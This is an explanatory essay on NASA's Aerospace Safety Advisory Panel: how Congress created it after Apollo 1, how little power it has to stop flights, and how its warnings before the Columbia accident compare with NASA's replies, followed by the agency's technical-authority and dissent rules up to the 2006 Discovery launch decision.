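# NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the Influence of Reviewers Who Cannot Veto

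## What is the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and what may it do?

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) is a committee of at most nine experts who advise the United States Congress and NASA's head, the Administrator, on the safety of NASA's work. Congress created it in 1967, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1. Its members visit NASA centers and contractors, question managers, hold public meetings, make formal recommendations and publish an annual report, giving priority to human spaceflight. They cannot stop a flight. NASA officials decide whether to fly, and they may go against the panel's advice.

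The panel publishes its warnings, and NASA's larger decisions about crewed flight are also public, so readers can compare the advice with what NASA then did and ask whether the advice made any difference. That comparison requires knowing what Congress authorized the panel to do.

### Origins

On the evening of January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad during one of the last tests before the first crewed Apollo flight. The astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died inside it. Officials at the time called the mission Apollo 204, the name used in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). The mission later became known as Apollo 1.

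A review board investigated. According to Apollo Explorer's copy of *Moonport*, a NASA history of the Apollo launch facilities, Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld were particularly concerned that the board had no investigators from outside government. Other members of Congress asked why the board had not examined whether weak management had let conditions approach disaster.

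Kurt Debus, who ran the Kennedy Space Center, told a House committee that he found it hard to explain why "we did not think deeply enough or were not inventive enough" to recognize the test as very hazardous. He testified that the same condition had existed since Alan Shepard's first flight, and that his people had considered the possibility of fire but had no concept of how fast one would spread. His testimony may be the best argument for outside review, though he did not offer it as one, because engineers who have run a procedure safely for years are badly placed to see what is wrong with it. Nobody can now say whether outsiders would have seen the danger.

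On June 28, 1967, the House voted 239 to 157 on a motion to send NASA's authorization bill back to committee with instructions to add an aerospace safety advisory panel, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The law that followed in August provided for a standing panel.

That law is also the reason sources disagree about the panel's age. Congress established the panel in section 6 of *Public Law 90-67* (1967), which authorized about $4.87 billion for NASA, a little over half of it for Apollo. The President approved the act on August 21, 1967, but its official short title is the "National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, 1968" because it covered fiscal year 1968, which had begun that July. NASA's current web page, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, and the panel's own annual report both give 1968 as the year of establishment. For the legal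 act, 1967 is correct, and NASA issued its internal instruction setting up the panel on December 7, 1967. The 1968 date is defensible only for the start of the panel's work, since NASA counts the panel's yearly fact-finding from that year.

### The statutory duties

The current law on the panel is section 31101 of title 51, in the U.S. Code's chapter *Safety* (2010). An official print in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, which the Government Publishing Office signed in April 2026, has the same membership rules and duties. Congress made the largest change to those duties in section 106 of the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which it passed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. By then, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had made one set of recommendations for NASA to meet before the shuttle flew again and another for it to meet in order to keep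 flying.

| Duty | As enacted in 1967 | Since the 2005 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Review and report | Safety studies and operations plans "referred to it" | The same, plus NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations |
| Advise on hazards | Existing or proposed facilities, and proposed operations | The same |
| Advise on standards | Whether existing or proposed safety standards are adequate | The same |
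| Advise on management and culture | No such duty | Management and culture related to safety |
| Other duties | Whatever the Administrator requests | The same |
| Annual report | No such duty in the statute | To the Administrator and to Congress |
| Who receives the advice | The Administrator | The Administrator and Congress |

The panel's duty to review covers only the studies and plans "referred to it," so somebody else chooses what it reviews. Its duty to advise on hazards has no such limit, and members may raise a danger in any proposed operation without being asked. Most of the warnings people remember the panel for fall under this second duty.

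The 2005 amendment changed the panel's audience more than its daily work. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967), an internal instruction, already required an annual report to the Administrator. NASA's history page, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports*, lists reports from 1971 on, except for 2003, when the sitting members resigned. Congress added a legal obligation to report and gave itself the right to hear from the panel directly. Before that, the statute entitled only the Administrator to receive the panel's advice, including advice the Administrator disliked.

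Adding management and culture to the panel's remit also widened what counts as a safety matter. A panel limited to advising on hazards and standards has to point to a component, a procedure or a rule. Since 2005 the panel has also been allowed to tell Congress that a program's managers discourage bad news, or that nobody is clearly in charge of a risk. The amendment's requirement for an annual evaluation of NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations applied only until the shuttle retired in 2011.

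### The panel at work

The Administrator appoints members to six-year terms. NASA staggered the first panel's terms at two, four and six years to keep some continuity. The statute allows no more than four members to be NASA officers or employees. The 1967 instruction also barred NASA employees from ever forming a majority, but the statute does not, so four could be a majority on a panel with many empty seats. NASA now expects most members to be special government employees, the category for outside experts who serve part-time. The panel designates its own chair, currently Susan Helms, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former astronaut.

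NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* sets out the panel's working arrangements. The Administrator renews it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advisers to the government. NASA pays for the panel and estimates the cost at $700,000 a year. This covers travel, meetings, report writing and the equivalent of at most two full-time NASA staff.

One of these is the Designated Federal Officer, a NASA civil servant whom the Administrator appoints and who also serves as the panel's executive director. This officer calls and adjourns every meeting and approves every agenda. In 1967, the chairman could call a special meeting, and had to if three members asked in writing. The NASA employees on the panel's staff also took direction from the chairman. On paper, the panel now depends more on the agency it reviews than it did then. The officer could keep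 a subject off the agenda, though neither document indicates that this has happened.

The panel holds about four full meetings a year. Members spend most of their effort on fact-finding, visiting NASA centers and contractor sites and talking with program managers and the Astronaut Office. They then discuss the results in a short public session; NASA scheduled ninety minutes for the one on August 31, 2026. At the June 2026 session, panel member and former astronaut Kent Rominger updated the public on Boeing's Starliner crew capsule. He described leadership changes at NASA and Boeing and the technical work remaining before the next, uncrewed flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA and Boeing were still assessing when that flight could launch.

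Panel members do little engineering of their own. In the preface to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they write that they "normally do not engage in specialized studies or detailed technical analyses". They judge other people's analyses, including those of NASA's internal and external review groups. With only two staff, the panel could hardly do its own. It can therefore ask whether NASA ran a test and whether the conclusion follows from the result, but it cannot rerun the test, and it will usually miss a flaw that nobody at NASA or its contractors has noticed or mentioned.

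The members can compare programs and watch how people talk about risk. In the same report, they say they routinely ask how NASA discusses and settles questions of risk, whatever the topic of the meeting. They look for "organizational silence", in which employees cannot or will not speak up about problems. They had seen no evidence of open retaliation against people who raised safety concerns, and thought it very unlikely, but they kept watching for subtler discouragement, such as a dismissive response to a worried engineer.

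Many of the panel's formal recommendations are equally broad. In 2021 it asked NASA to write a strategic vision covering at least twenty years and to set up a "board of directors", including the heads of its centers, to manage risk across the agency. Three years later the panel credited NASA with substantial progress. The influence of such advice is hard to trace because an agency may reorganize itself for many reasons, and a good many of the changes that follow will fit a recommendation for better governance. A recommendation about one mission or piece of hardware is a fairer test of the panel's influence, since one can check whether NASA was already planning to do what the panel asked.

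The panel's charter describes it as a nondiscretionary committee that statute requires, a protection most advisers lack. The charter expires after two years unless the Administrator renews it, and the Administrator may end it sooner, but the law establishing a panel would remain in force. NASA's science advisers had less protection. *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026) reported that several NASA committees, including the Astrophysics Advisory Committee, ended soon after the start of President Trump's second term. NASA called this a restructuring that merged several committees into one. An Administrator who wanted a less outspoken safety panel would have to use appointments, money and staff, or persuade Congress to change the law.

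### What the panel lacks

Section 31101 gives the panel no role in approving flights. Its members do not sign launch decisions, and NASA does not need their consent to proceed. Congress also gave them no power to halt a test, a production line or a mission under way. In the charter, NASA describes the panel's function only as "advisory." Some NASA engineers, safety officers and medical officers do approve requirements and waivers independently of the program manager, under a system NASA calls technical authority, but the panel is not part of that system.

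The panel also has no subpoena power and no statutory right to documents. In its 1967 instruction, NASA promised the panel "all information required" for its advisory work, through reports and through site visits that the panel would arrange through the Administrator. The promise covered contractors as well as NASA. But an agency can rewrite its own instruction, and the current charter has no equivalent clause. If a manager withholds a study, the panel's remedy is to complain to the Administrator or to Congress.

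The panel has to exert its influence through those two audiences. The Administrator can order a change, and Congress can hold hearings, attach conditions to funding or amend the law. The panel also has some control over timing, since under its charter it reports time-critical findings immediately instead of waiting for the annual report. It also publishes its findings. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who served on the astrophysics committee, told Riddle that NASA had sometimes not listened to its advice, and that members "felt it was really important to get it down on record". A warning on record cannot stop a launch, but an official who proceeds despite it knows that investigators will read it if the flight goes wrong.

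### Terms

The panel is an *advisory reviewer*, a person or body that may examine a plan and make recommendations, while someone else decides. Artemis IV, a planned mission to land astronauts on the Moon, is a current example. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that the panel was about to open a recommendation asking Administrator Jared Isaacman to re-examine the plans, which he may decline to do.

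Someone holds a *veto* over a plan's owner if they can stop the plan and the owner cannot overrule them alone. Suppose NASA's rules required the chief engineer's consent to launch Artemis IV, and the program manager could not waive the requirement. The chief engineer would then hold a veto over the program manager, but not over an Administrator who could reverse the refusal.

A *gate* is a point that a plan cannot pass without a recorded approval. At the Flight Readiness Review, NASA's responsible officials state whether a mission is ready to fly. The review is a gate if the launch cannot proceed without their recorded agreement. A gate need not include a veto. For example, if the only person who has to sign is the one who wants to fly, the gate does little more than create a record of that person's approval.

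An *override* is a decision to go ahead despite a reviewer's objection. Isaacman would be overriding the panel if he considered its advice on Artemis IV and flew the existing plan anyway, but not if the advice never reached him. Outsiders usually need meeting minutes, letters or testimony to tell the two cases apart.

The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines whether safety or danger must be shown before a decision is made. In the June 2026 session, Rominger listed overheating in the structures around Starliner's thrusters among the constraints on its next flight. If that flight has to wait until engineers show that they have dealt with the heat, the burden is on the people who want to fly. Under the opposite rule, Starliner would fly unless somebody showed that the heat would cause a failure. The two rules would usually lead to the same decision if test data were thorough, but data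 are often thin in spaceflight because vehicles fly so seldom, and then the choice of rule alone may determine the decision.

Last, a *duty to respond* is an obligation to accept or reject a recommendation in writing, with reasons. Under such a duty, Isaacman could still refuse to change Artemis IV, but he would have to explain his refusal in writing. Congress did not include this duty in section 31101, so any written replies the panel gets from NASA have another basis.

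## What did the panel warn of before Columbia, and why did the flights go on?

In May 2001 and May 2002, before the loss of Columbia, NASA officials replied in writing to each finding in the panel's latest annual report, marking it "concur" or "nonconcur". The panel published the replies with its own view of each. NASA agreed with almost everything the panel wrote about the space shuttle, and it kept flying. The panel's members worried about the shuttle's later years, but in their shuttle findings for 2000, 2001 and 2002 they never asked NASA to ground it.

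### The warnings

In the late 1990s, the panel worried mainly about the workforce, which NASA and its contractors had cut. In 1999 the panel concentrated on shortages of critical skills and the recruitment of new graduates, according to a summary in its *Annual Report for 2002* (2003). NASA had resumed hiring by the time of the panel's *Annual Report for 2000* (2001), and the panel, chaired by Richard Blomberg, turned to how long the shuttle would have to last.

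NASA was then planning only as far as 2012, although the International Space Station would need the shuttle for longer and no replacement was in sight. The panel explained how a short horizon could make flying more dangerous. Managers put off upgrades that take years to develop because they look like a poor use of money on a vehicle about to retire. If the vehicle then stays in service, its crews fly for years without those upgrades. The panel wanted NASA, the White House and Congress to commit to flying the shuttle for the station's whole life and to plan accordingly.

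A year later, the panel thought the situation had worsened. Its *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) said that NASA was spending money meant for long-term safety on current operations, and that the panel's concerns had "never been greater". It listed upgrades that NASA had stopped or postponed, including better monitoring of the main engines and the second phase of a cockpit computer upgrade. NASA had also reduced its electric auxiliary power unit project to a technology study because of the unit's cost and weight. The panel had expected that unit to reduce risk more than any other proposed improvement to the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew.

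In the same report the panel praised NASA's current operations and stressed that safety "has not yet been compromised". Blomberg explained the apparent contradiction to a House subcommittee in April 2002, shortly after his term ended. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he argued that after more than 100 missions the shuttle's engineers knew its weaknesses well and could always meet the safety requirements, improvising if necessary. But as parts outlive their design lives, they begin to fail in new ways, and the engineers' knowledge of the vehicle is no longer fully valid. Meanwhile, the people best able to notice a new kind of failure were retiring.

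He had a recent example from a countdown, when a weld failed in a fuel line on the mobile launch platform, which NASA had built for Apollo. Nobody had inspected that weld for many years, presumably because nobody expected it to break. The failure delayed the launch but did no other harm.

Blomberg told the subcommittee that he had never been as concerned for shuttle safety in all his years on the panel. His concern was "not for the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that". He gave no date, and said that nobody would know for sure when the safety margin had eroded too far. Three more shuttles flew that year and the next mission was Columbia's last, which makes his warning look more like a forecast than it was.

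The warnings were easy to find. Blomberg told a Senate subcommittee about the shuttle's long-term risks in September 2001, and SpaceNews (2001) published his statement. *Report raises concerns about NASA safety* (Foust, 2002) covered the 2001 report the day after its release.

### NASA's replies

The table lists the panel's main requests about the shuttle alongside NASA's answers. The requests on the planning horizon and crew escape come from the report for 2000, and the others come from the report for 2001. The last column is based on the panel's report for 2002.

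| Subject | What the panel asked for | NASA's reply | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | A plan to fly the shuttle until a replacement could realistically be ready | Concur. The shuttle would probably fly until at least 2020 | NASA had begun a program to extend the shuttle's service life |
| Budget | An appraisal of what it would cost to keep risk from rising | Concur. NASA's operating plans already identified the sums | The panel closed the recommendation |
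| Upgrades | Every attempt to keep those that improved safety | Concur, but several needed upgrades had no funding | First phase of the cockpit upgrade funded, second phase unfunded |
| Ground equipment and buildings | Rapid renewal of whatever safety depended on | Concur. Money would go where it reduced risk most, as it became available | The maintenance backlog was still growing |
| Workforce | Faster action to keep critical skills | Concur. NASA listed hiring, training and mentoring schemes | Better planning, but a quarter of NASA's employees would be eligible to retire within five years |
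| Engineering drawings | Fewer drawings with outstanding changes | Concur. NASA had updated the most important drawings of the heat-shield tiles | Over 1,600 drawings still had more than ten outstanding changes |
| Crew escape | A better escape system as soon as possible | Concur. NASA had started a study | No commitment to build one |

NASA concurred with nineteen of the twenty findings in the report for 2001. The exception concerned the X-38, a prototype lifeboat for the space station. The panel wanted NASA to continue the project through a test in space, but NASA was shutting it down because it did not think a single-purpose vehicle was worth the investment. This was also one of the few recommendations that NASA could not accept without committing to an expensive, named project, whereas it could agree to make "every attempt" to keep upgrades without committing to any spending.

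NASA could write "concur" even when it refused a recommendation. In its report for 2000, the panel found that the lines of the orbiter's three hydraulic systems ran so close together that one catastrophic failure nearby might disable all three, and it asked NASA to separate them as it separated critical wiring. NASA wrote "concur" but argued that it already gave the lines and the wiring the same consideration. In its analyses, it had found no credible single failure that would cause a total loss of hydraulic power, although it acknowledged that neither the lines nor the wiring had protection against extreme external events. The panel could not repeat the analysis and closed the finding, remarking that NASA had evaluated the arrangement and was "satisfied that it is OK".

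The out-of-date drawings are a better test of influence, because the panel could count them. When engineers changed part of the orbiter, they often recorded the change in a separate engineering order instead of updating the drawing. Anyone using the drawing then had to consult the orders as well, and might misread them. In February 2000, about 1,500 drawings had more than ten orders outstanding, while common aerospace practice allowed no more than five. The panel raised the problem in its next three annual reports. NASA agreed each time and updated 50 much-used drawings of the heat-shield tiles in 2001, but the total rose. In an August 2002 paper, the panel told the Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that 70 drawings had more than 30 orders outstanding and that it could not overstate the importance of fixing this. In its next annual report, it commended the shuttle's managers for their positive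 response.

The panel had more success in getting NASA to plan further ahead. It asked for a longer planning horizon in February 2001, and NASA agreed that May, but the panel judged that "external constraints" had then negated the reply. At the panel's annual meeting in March 2002, O'Keefe asked it to consider how NASA might fly the shuttle safely for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. Later that month Frederick Gregory, the new head of NASA's Office of Space Flight, told the shuttle program to identify the upgrades and investments it would need to fly safely through 2020. Gregory had previously been NASA's safety chief, which made him an ex officio member of the panel. *Statement of Frederick D. Gregory, Associate Administrator, NASA Office of Space Flight* (Gregory, 2002) sets out the plans for the shuttle that he presented to the same House subcommittee that heard Blomberg.

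That sequence is fairly good evidence that the panel's advice mattered, though the panel was not alone in giving it. In its May 2001 reply, NASA cited its own and industry's studies, which had found no compelling case for replacing the shuttle until late in the following decade. NASA might have extended the shuttle's life anyway, and the panel's support may just have made the decision easier to defend.

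The panel also wanted the aviation safety officer at each NASA center to report directly to the center's director. NASA declined in 2001, preferring that the officers work for the managers of flight operations. After several accidents and incidents, the Dryden Flight Research Center adopted the direct reporting line as part of its response. The panel welcomed the change and closed its general recommendation, although NASA as a whole still disagreed with it.

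### A new panel in 2001

The panel's membership changed abruptly during these exchanges. In April 2001, two months after the panel submitted its report for 2000, NASA gave it a new charter that required members to rotate. Soon afterwards, five of the nine members and two consultants were asked to step down, and a sixth member left at about the same time. The panel wrote in its report for 2001 that the requests were meant to begin the succession that the new charter required.

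The dates could also mean that NASA removed members for their recent criticism of its planning, but the choice of successors counts against this. Five of the six new members were already working for the panel as consultants, and Blomberg stayed on as chair. The panel's next report was also no milder. Blomberg told Congress that it contained the strongest safety concern the panel had voiced in his fifteen years there.

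Whatever its motive, the turnover delayed the panel's work, and the new members were only becoming fully integrated as the year ended. Blomberg and the two other remaining members from before the change retired in 2002, so none of the nine people who had served at the start of 2001 was on the panel when it wrote its last report before the accident. The panel lost these members while it was warning NASA about the loss of experienced staff.

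That last report was much more positive. Under a new chair, Shirley McCarty, the panel welcomed the decision to extend the shuttle's life and praised the program's "excellent safety record". The panel called the Flight Readiness Review disciplined and complete, and saw no sign that workers were reluctant to raise concerns. O'Keefe had asked whether the shuttle needed an independent safety office outside NASA. The panel advised that it did not, as long as the shuttle program kept its own safety functions and NASA's headquarters safety office kept its say in launch decisions.

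The change of members may explain some of the change in tone, but NASA had also just granted the panel's main request. The report was still harsh in places. The panel worried that NASA's safety offices no longer had independent lines of reporting and funding, and observed that employees thought a job in one would end their careers. It wrote that NASA had "a culture of fixing the immediate symptom or problem" and did not learn enough from failures. It also noted that technicians had missed several dangerous flaws in the shuttle until late in the launch process because their instructions, which they had followed correctly, did not tell them to look for those flaws.

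The members finished the report before the accident and published it in March 2003, adding only a page of condolences. A correction slip dated March 24 changed the status of three earlier recommendations, on budgets, spare parts and infrastructure, from "continuing" to "closed". This was probably bookkeeping, since the panel treated any earlier finding it had not renewed as closed. Still, seven weeks after the loss of Columbia, the panel formally recorded that it was no longer pursuing the original version of its best-known warning about money.

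### The loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the leading edge of the left wing, according to the investigators' summary published by Spaceflight Now. During reentry on February 1, superheated air entered the wing through the hole the foam had made. Columbia broke up, and its crew of seven died.

None of the panel's shuttle findings for 2000, 2001 or 2002 concerned foam or damage to the wing, and Blomberg did not mention either to the House. In its report for 2001, the panel did describe how foreign objects could puncture the cooling tubes of a main engine's nozzle and force the engine to shut down early. Its activity log for May 2002 also includes a review of process and quality at the Michoud factory in Louisiana, where NASA's contractor made the fuel tanks, and an assessment of foreign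 object debris at the launch pads.

The accident also did not closely match the panel's warnings. It had expected trouble from old hardware and from the loss of the people who understood it, but the foam came from the external tank, the one major part of the shuttle that NASA threw away and replaced on every flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devotes whole chapters to NASA's history, budgets, culture and organization. The investigators wrote that they had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would improve the shuttle's safety unless NASA changed its management. Their proposals included an independent engineering authority inside the agency. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a news article from the time, quotes their conclusion that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also quotes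 their list of organizational causes, which includes years of resource constraints, schedule pressures and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight.

The panel's record against that list is mixed. It had complained about resources for years, and its plea for a firm national commitment to the shuttle was close to the board's point about vision. But it had been reassuring about schedule pressure. In its report for 2000, it was convinced that the principle "Safety first, schedule second" was "alive and well". Its 2002 remark about fixing symptoms anticipated part of the board's criticism of NASA's culture, but in the same report it found a workforce willing to speak up and a sound process for approving launches.

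The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalled that Congress had been seeking an independent organization to oversee spaceflight and had intended the panel to be "a senior advisory committee to NASA", which is a rather different thing. Flight International reported, in its own wording, that the board had dubbed the panel ineffective. That is hard to dispute as a description of the panel's effect on the accident, but it is too harsh as a general verdict, because the panel helped lengthen the planning horizon.

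### Resignation and a new charter

All eleven of the panel's remaining members and consultants resigned in late September 2003. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* linked their departure to criticism from Congress and the accident report. McCarty wrote in a letter to O'Keefe that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", according to NASA's announcement, which SpaceNews published.

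O'Keefe approved a new charter on November 18, 2003. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004) explained that the charter required quarterly reports instead of annual ones, and special assessments with immediate feedback. According to NASA's announcement of the nine new members, also in SpaceNews, they would serve two-year terms, for at most six years, and could call on the engineers of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center for technical support. In principle this addressed a weakness that the hydraulic lines had exposed, since the panel could now ask engineers outside the shuttle program to check the program's analysis, although those engineers still worked for NASA.

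NASA also chose a different kind of member. The 2002 panel had included a former shuttle commander, a former director of shuttle processing and a former chief engineer for the shuttle's main engines. NASA said that none of the new members had ever been its employee or contractor. They came from the armed forces, universities, an airline and companies such as DuPont and Alcoa, and one had served on the Columbia board. Members who had never run NASA's processes would be less inclined to trust them. They would also know less about where a shuttle was likely to break, though the old panel had that knowledge and still missed the foam.

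None of the revisions that NASA announced gave the panel a say in whether to launch.

### Would a veto have stopped the flight?

There is a real case for describing Columbia as a story of an ignored warning. In successive reports and before both houses of Congress, the panel described a shuttle program that was using up its safety margin. NASA agreed in writing, then kept postponing improvements. It had intended to spend more on safety. According to congressional testimony published by SpaceNews, the shuttle's safety allocation was $256 million in fiscal year 2001, and NASA requested $406 million for 2002. But the same testimony described rising costs in running the orbiters, and by early 2002 the panel was reporting that budget pressure had forced out upgrades that engineers had planned. The investigation board later counted resource constraints among the causes of the accident.

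The argument that the warning was too general to act on is stronger, at least for this flight. A manager who accepted everything in the panel's reports would have asked for a larger budget, bought spare parts, updated drawings and hired engineers, none of which would have kept the foam on the tank. Even a new escape system might not have saved the crew, because the panel's 2002 recommendation covered powered flight, and Columbia broke up on its unpowered return. O'Keefe also seems to have wanted more definite advice. After the report for 2001, he asked the panel for specific recommendations that NASA could carry out at once, according to SpaceRef's *Spacelift Washington*, a 2002 interview with Blomberg.

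Even with a veto over each launch, the panel would almost certainly have approved Columbia's flight. Its log for 2002 lists a readiness review for each of the year's five shuttle flights, so its members would have had regular opportunities to refuse. But they called that year's reviews disciplined and complete. They had recorded no objection to Columbia's flight, so NASA did not override them by launching.

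The panel would also have had a reason not to use a veto on general grounds. It considered any long grounding of the shuttle an unacceptable safety risk, because NASA might then lose the space station, which could endanger people on the ground when it fell. The panel would therefore have looked for a specific, serious defect before stopping a launch. NASA's managers were already postponing launches for such defects without any order from the panel. In 2002 they did so over leaking gas lines and over cracks in the liners of the orbiters' fuel lines.

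With a veto, a bolder panel might have grounded the shuttles until Congress paid for the missing upgrades. Columbia would then not have flown in January 2003, and its crew would have lived. This is the only scenario in which a veto would have saved them, and it would have done so by luck, because the panel would have been objecting to the missing upgrades rather than the foam. The foam would still have been a danger when flights resumed, unless someone had used the pause to look for the problem.

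Requiring NASA to prove before each launch that debris could not cripple the orbiter might have helped more. Its engineers would then have had to examine what foam could do to a wing. But someone would still have had to include debris in the list of dangers to rule out, and the panel had not done so.

In the *Spacelift Washington* interview, Blomberg complained that people always asked whether the ageing ground equipment posed an immediate safety problem. He said the answer was "probably no", but that the equipment would later fail in ways nobody had anticipated. If he had been voting on a launch, he would have had to give much the same answer about the whole shuttle. He was worried about decisions on budgets and upgrades, which NASA, the White House and Congress made long before any particular shuttle reached the launch pad. The panel could have used a power to stop launches to influence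 those decisions only if it had been willing to ground the fleet over them.

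## Who at NASA can stop a launch?

Several NASA officials can withhold an approval that a launch needs, but more senior officials can overrule them, and the Administrator can overrule them all. The Columbia investigators wanted to take some of these decisions away from the shuttle's managers. NASA adopted much of their plan, but an Administrator could still launch despite objections from the agency's chief engineer and head of safety, as Michael Griffin did in 2006.

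### What the investigators proposed

Before the Columbia accident, the managers who controlled the shuttle program's schedule and budget also granted the waivers that let the shuttle fly without meeting a technical requirement. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that 3,233 of them had waivers, and that NASA had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

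NASA's safety staff could not easily object, because the programs they checked also funded their work. One official at the Johnson Space Center ran the center's shuttle safety division, managed safety for the shuttle program and represented headquarters at important reviews, so before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The safety office at headquarters signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, on which senior officials record their agreement to launch. But the safety organization could not do its own detailed analyses, so its signature added little to the program's judgment.

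The board looked for better models outside NASA. The Navy had started a safety program called SUBSAFE after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. A SUBSAFE program manager cannot adjust a requirement without approval from two other organizations, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and certifies by letter that each is ready. The board credited these checks with helping to hold the failure rate to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. That comparison is rough, since the Air Force and commercial customers may have flown different rockets and accepted different risks.

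The board recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board separately recommended that NASA give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick.

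The power to define an anomaly might have mattered most for Columbia. Foam had struck a booster two flights earlier, and managers cleared the next launch on an argument that the head of Columbia's mission management team later called "lousy". They did not discuss the strike in Columbia's readiness review. An outside authority could have classed the strike as an anomaly and required an explanation before the next flight, but only if its engineers had worried more about foam than the program's did.

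The board also considered a true veto. In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, while NASA and its main contractor held the others. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent safety function should have the authority to stop launch preparations. Its formal recommendations left open whether the Administrator could restart them.

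### What NASA built

NASA first created an Independent Technical Authority and appointed engineers called technical warrant holders, who had their own budgets and chain of management. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", who also worked on the projects under review. Griffin became Administrator in 2005. After the shuttle's first flight since Columbia, he and the chief engineer moved technical authority into NASA's existing engineering organizations.

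NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present them as an implementation of the board's recommendation, which is partly true. Under NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020), the authorities are funded separately from the programs and rule on waiver requests. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) called the separation of programs from institutional bodies like these the cornerstone of NASA's organization.

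The board had asked for a single authority with no connection to schedule or cost. NASA instead delegates the powers through its ordinary hierarchy. Those for engineering and safety pass from the Administrator to the associate administrator, then to the chief engineer or the safety chief, and then to the directors of NASA's centers. The center directors have their own reasons to want programs to succeed on time. The program manager also remains "ultimately responsible" for safety.

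NASA last revised the handbook in December 2023. Its printed expiry date is January 29, 2025, although a list of directives in NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying To Erase NASA's DEIA Directives Here They Are* (2025) gives June 30, 2025. Both dates have passed, and NASA has since reorganized its headquarters, so some details may have changed.

### From waiver to launch

Suppose a program wants to fly a fuel tank that does not meet a rule on shedding foam. The table shows how the request to fly it would move upward under the handbook, except that the entry for the Flight Readiness Review describes what happened in 2006.

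| Step | Who can refuse | Who can overrule the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a waiver | The organization that set the rule, or its delegate | Management at the next level up |
| Technical authority's position | The engineering, safety or medical authority concerned | More senior officials, up to the Administrator |
| Formal dissent | Nobody. The dissent only sends the decision upward | Each manager who hears it, until the appeals reach the Administrator |
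| Flight Readiness Review | Senior officials can vote "no-go" and decline to concur on the certificate | The Administrator |
| Final decision | The Administrator | Nobody else at NASA |

The technical authority is strongest at the first step, when the program must ask for relief from the rule. The program manager cannot grant that relief alone, so the authority has a veto over the program manager, though not over the managers above them both. The program also has the burden of proof, at least formally, because the rule applies until somebody approves an exception. In practice, that burden may be light, since NASA calls such adjustments "both an expected and accepted part" of setting requirements.

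If the waiver is approved, an engineer who disagrees can support the decision anyway or raise a formal dissent. In a dissent, the two sides have to agree on the facts, set out their positions and present them together to the next level of management. An engineer who disagrees with the result can appeal again, as far as the Administrator.

The burden of proof now falls on the engineer who objects. The engineer needs a "clear and sound rationale", and NASA will not accept "vague or unyielding opposition". Without some such rule, one stubborn person could delay every launch. But the rule is hard on an engineer whose complaint is that nobody has the data. During Columbia's final flight, managers refused to obtain images of the wing, which left engineers to prove without them that the foam had done serious damage. The board called this an inversion of the burden of proof. Under the current rules,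 those engineers could argue that the missing images were themselves a sound reason to object, but a senior manager would decide whether to accept that argument.

A manager who rejects a dissent must explain the decision to the dissenter and to the officials above them. This is close to a duty to respond, although the handbook does not require a written explanation. Its rules on dissent also do not require a program to stop work during an appeal, so an engineer who objects late in a countdown needs a quick hearing, which a center director may request.

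### Discovery's flight in 2006

The best-known test of a formal "no" to a launch came in June 2006, before NASA wrote the current handbook. The agency was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second flight since the loss of Columbia. Engineers had removed more than 30 pounds of foam from the external tank, but the danger from its ice/frost ramps remained. The ramps were pieces of foam, each weighing about a pound and a half, that covered brackets on the outside of the tank. News reports counted either 34 or 37 of them.

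NASA's engineering directorate rated the danger from the ramps "probable/catastrophic". According to SpaceNews, this meant NASA would probably lose an orbiter to the problem within 100 flights. The agency planned to fly at most 18 times before retiring the shuttle in 2010.

A rough calculation helps explain the disagreement that followed, although the rating was not an exact probability. Suppose "probably" means a 50 percent chance over 100 flights, with the same risk each time. The risk is then about 0.7 percent on one flight and 12 percent over 18 flights. If "probably" means 90 percent, those risks rise to about 2.3 and 34 percent. Someone might therefore accept the risk of one launch but not of flying the same ramps until 2010.

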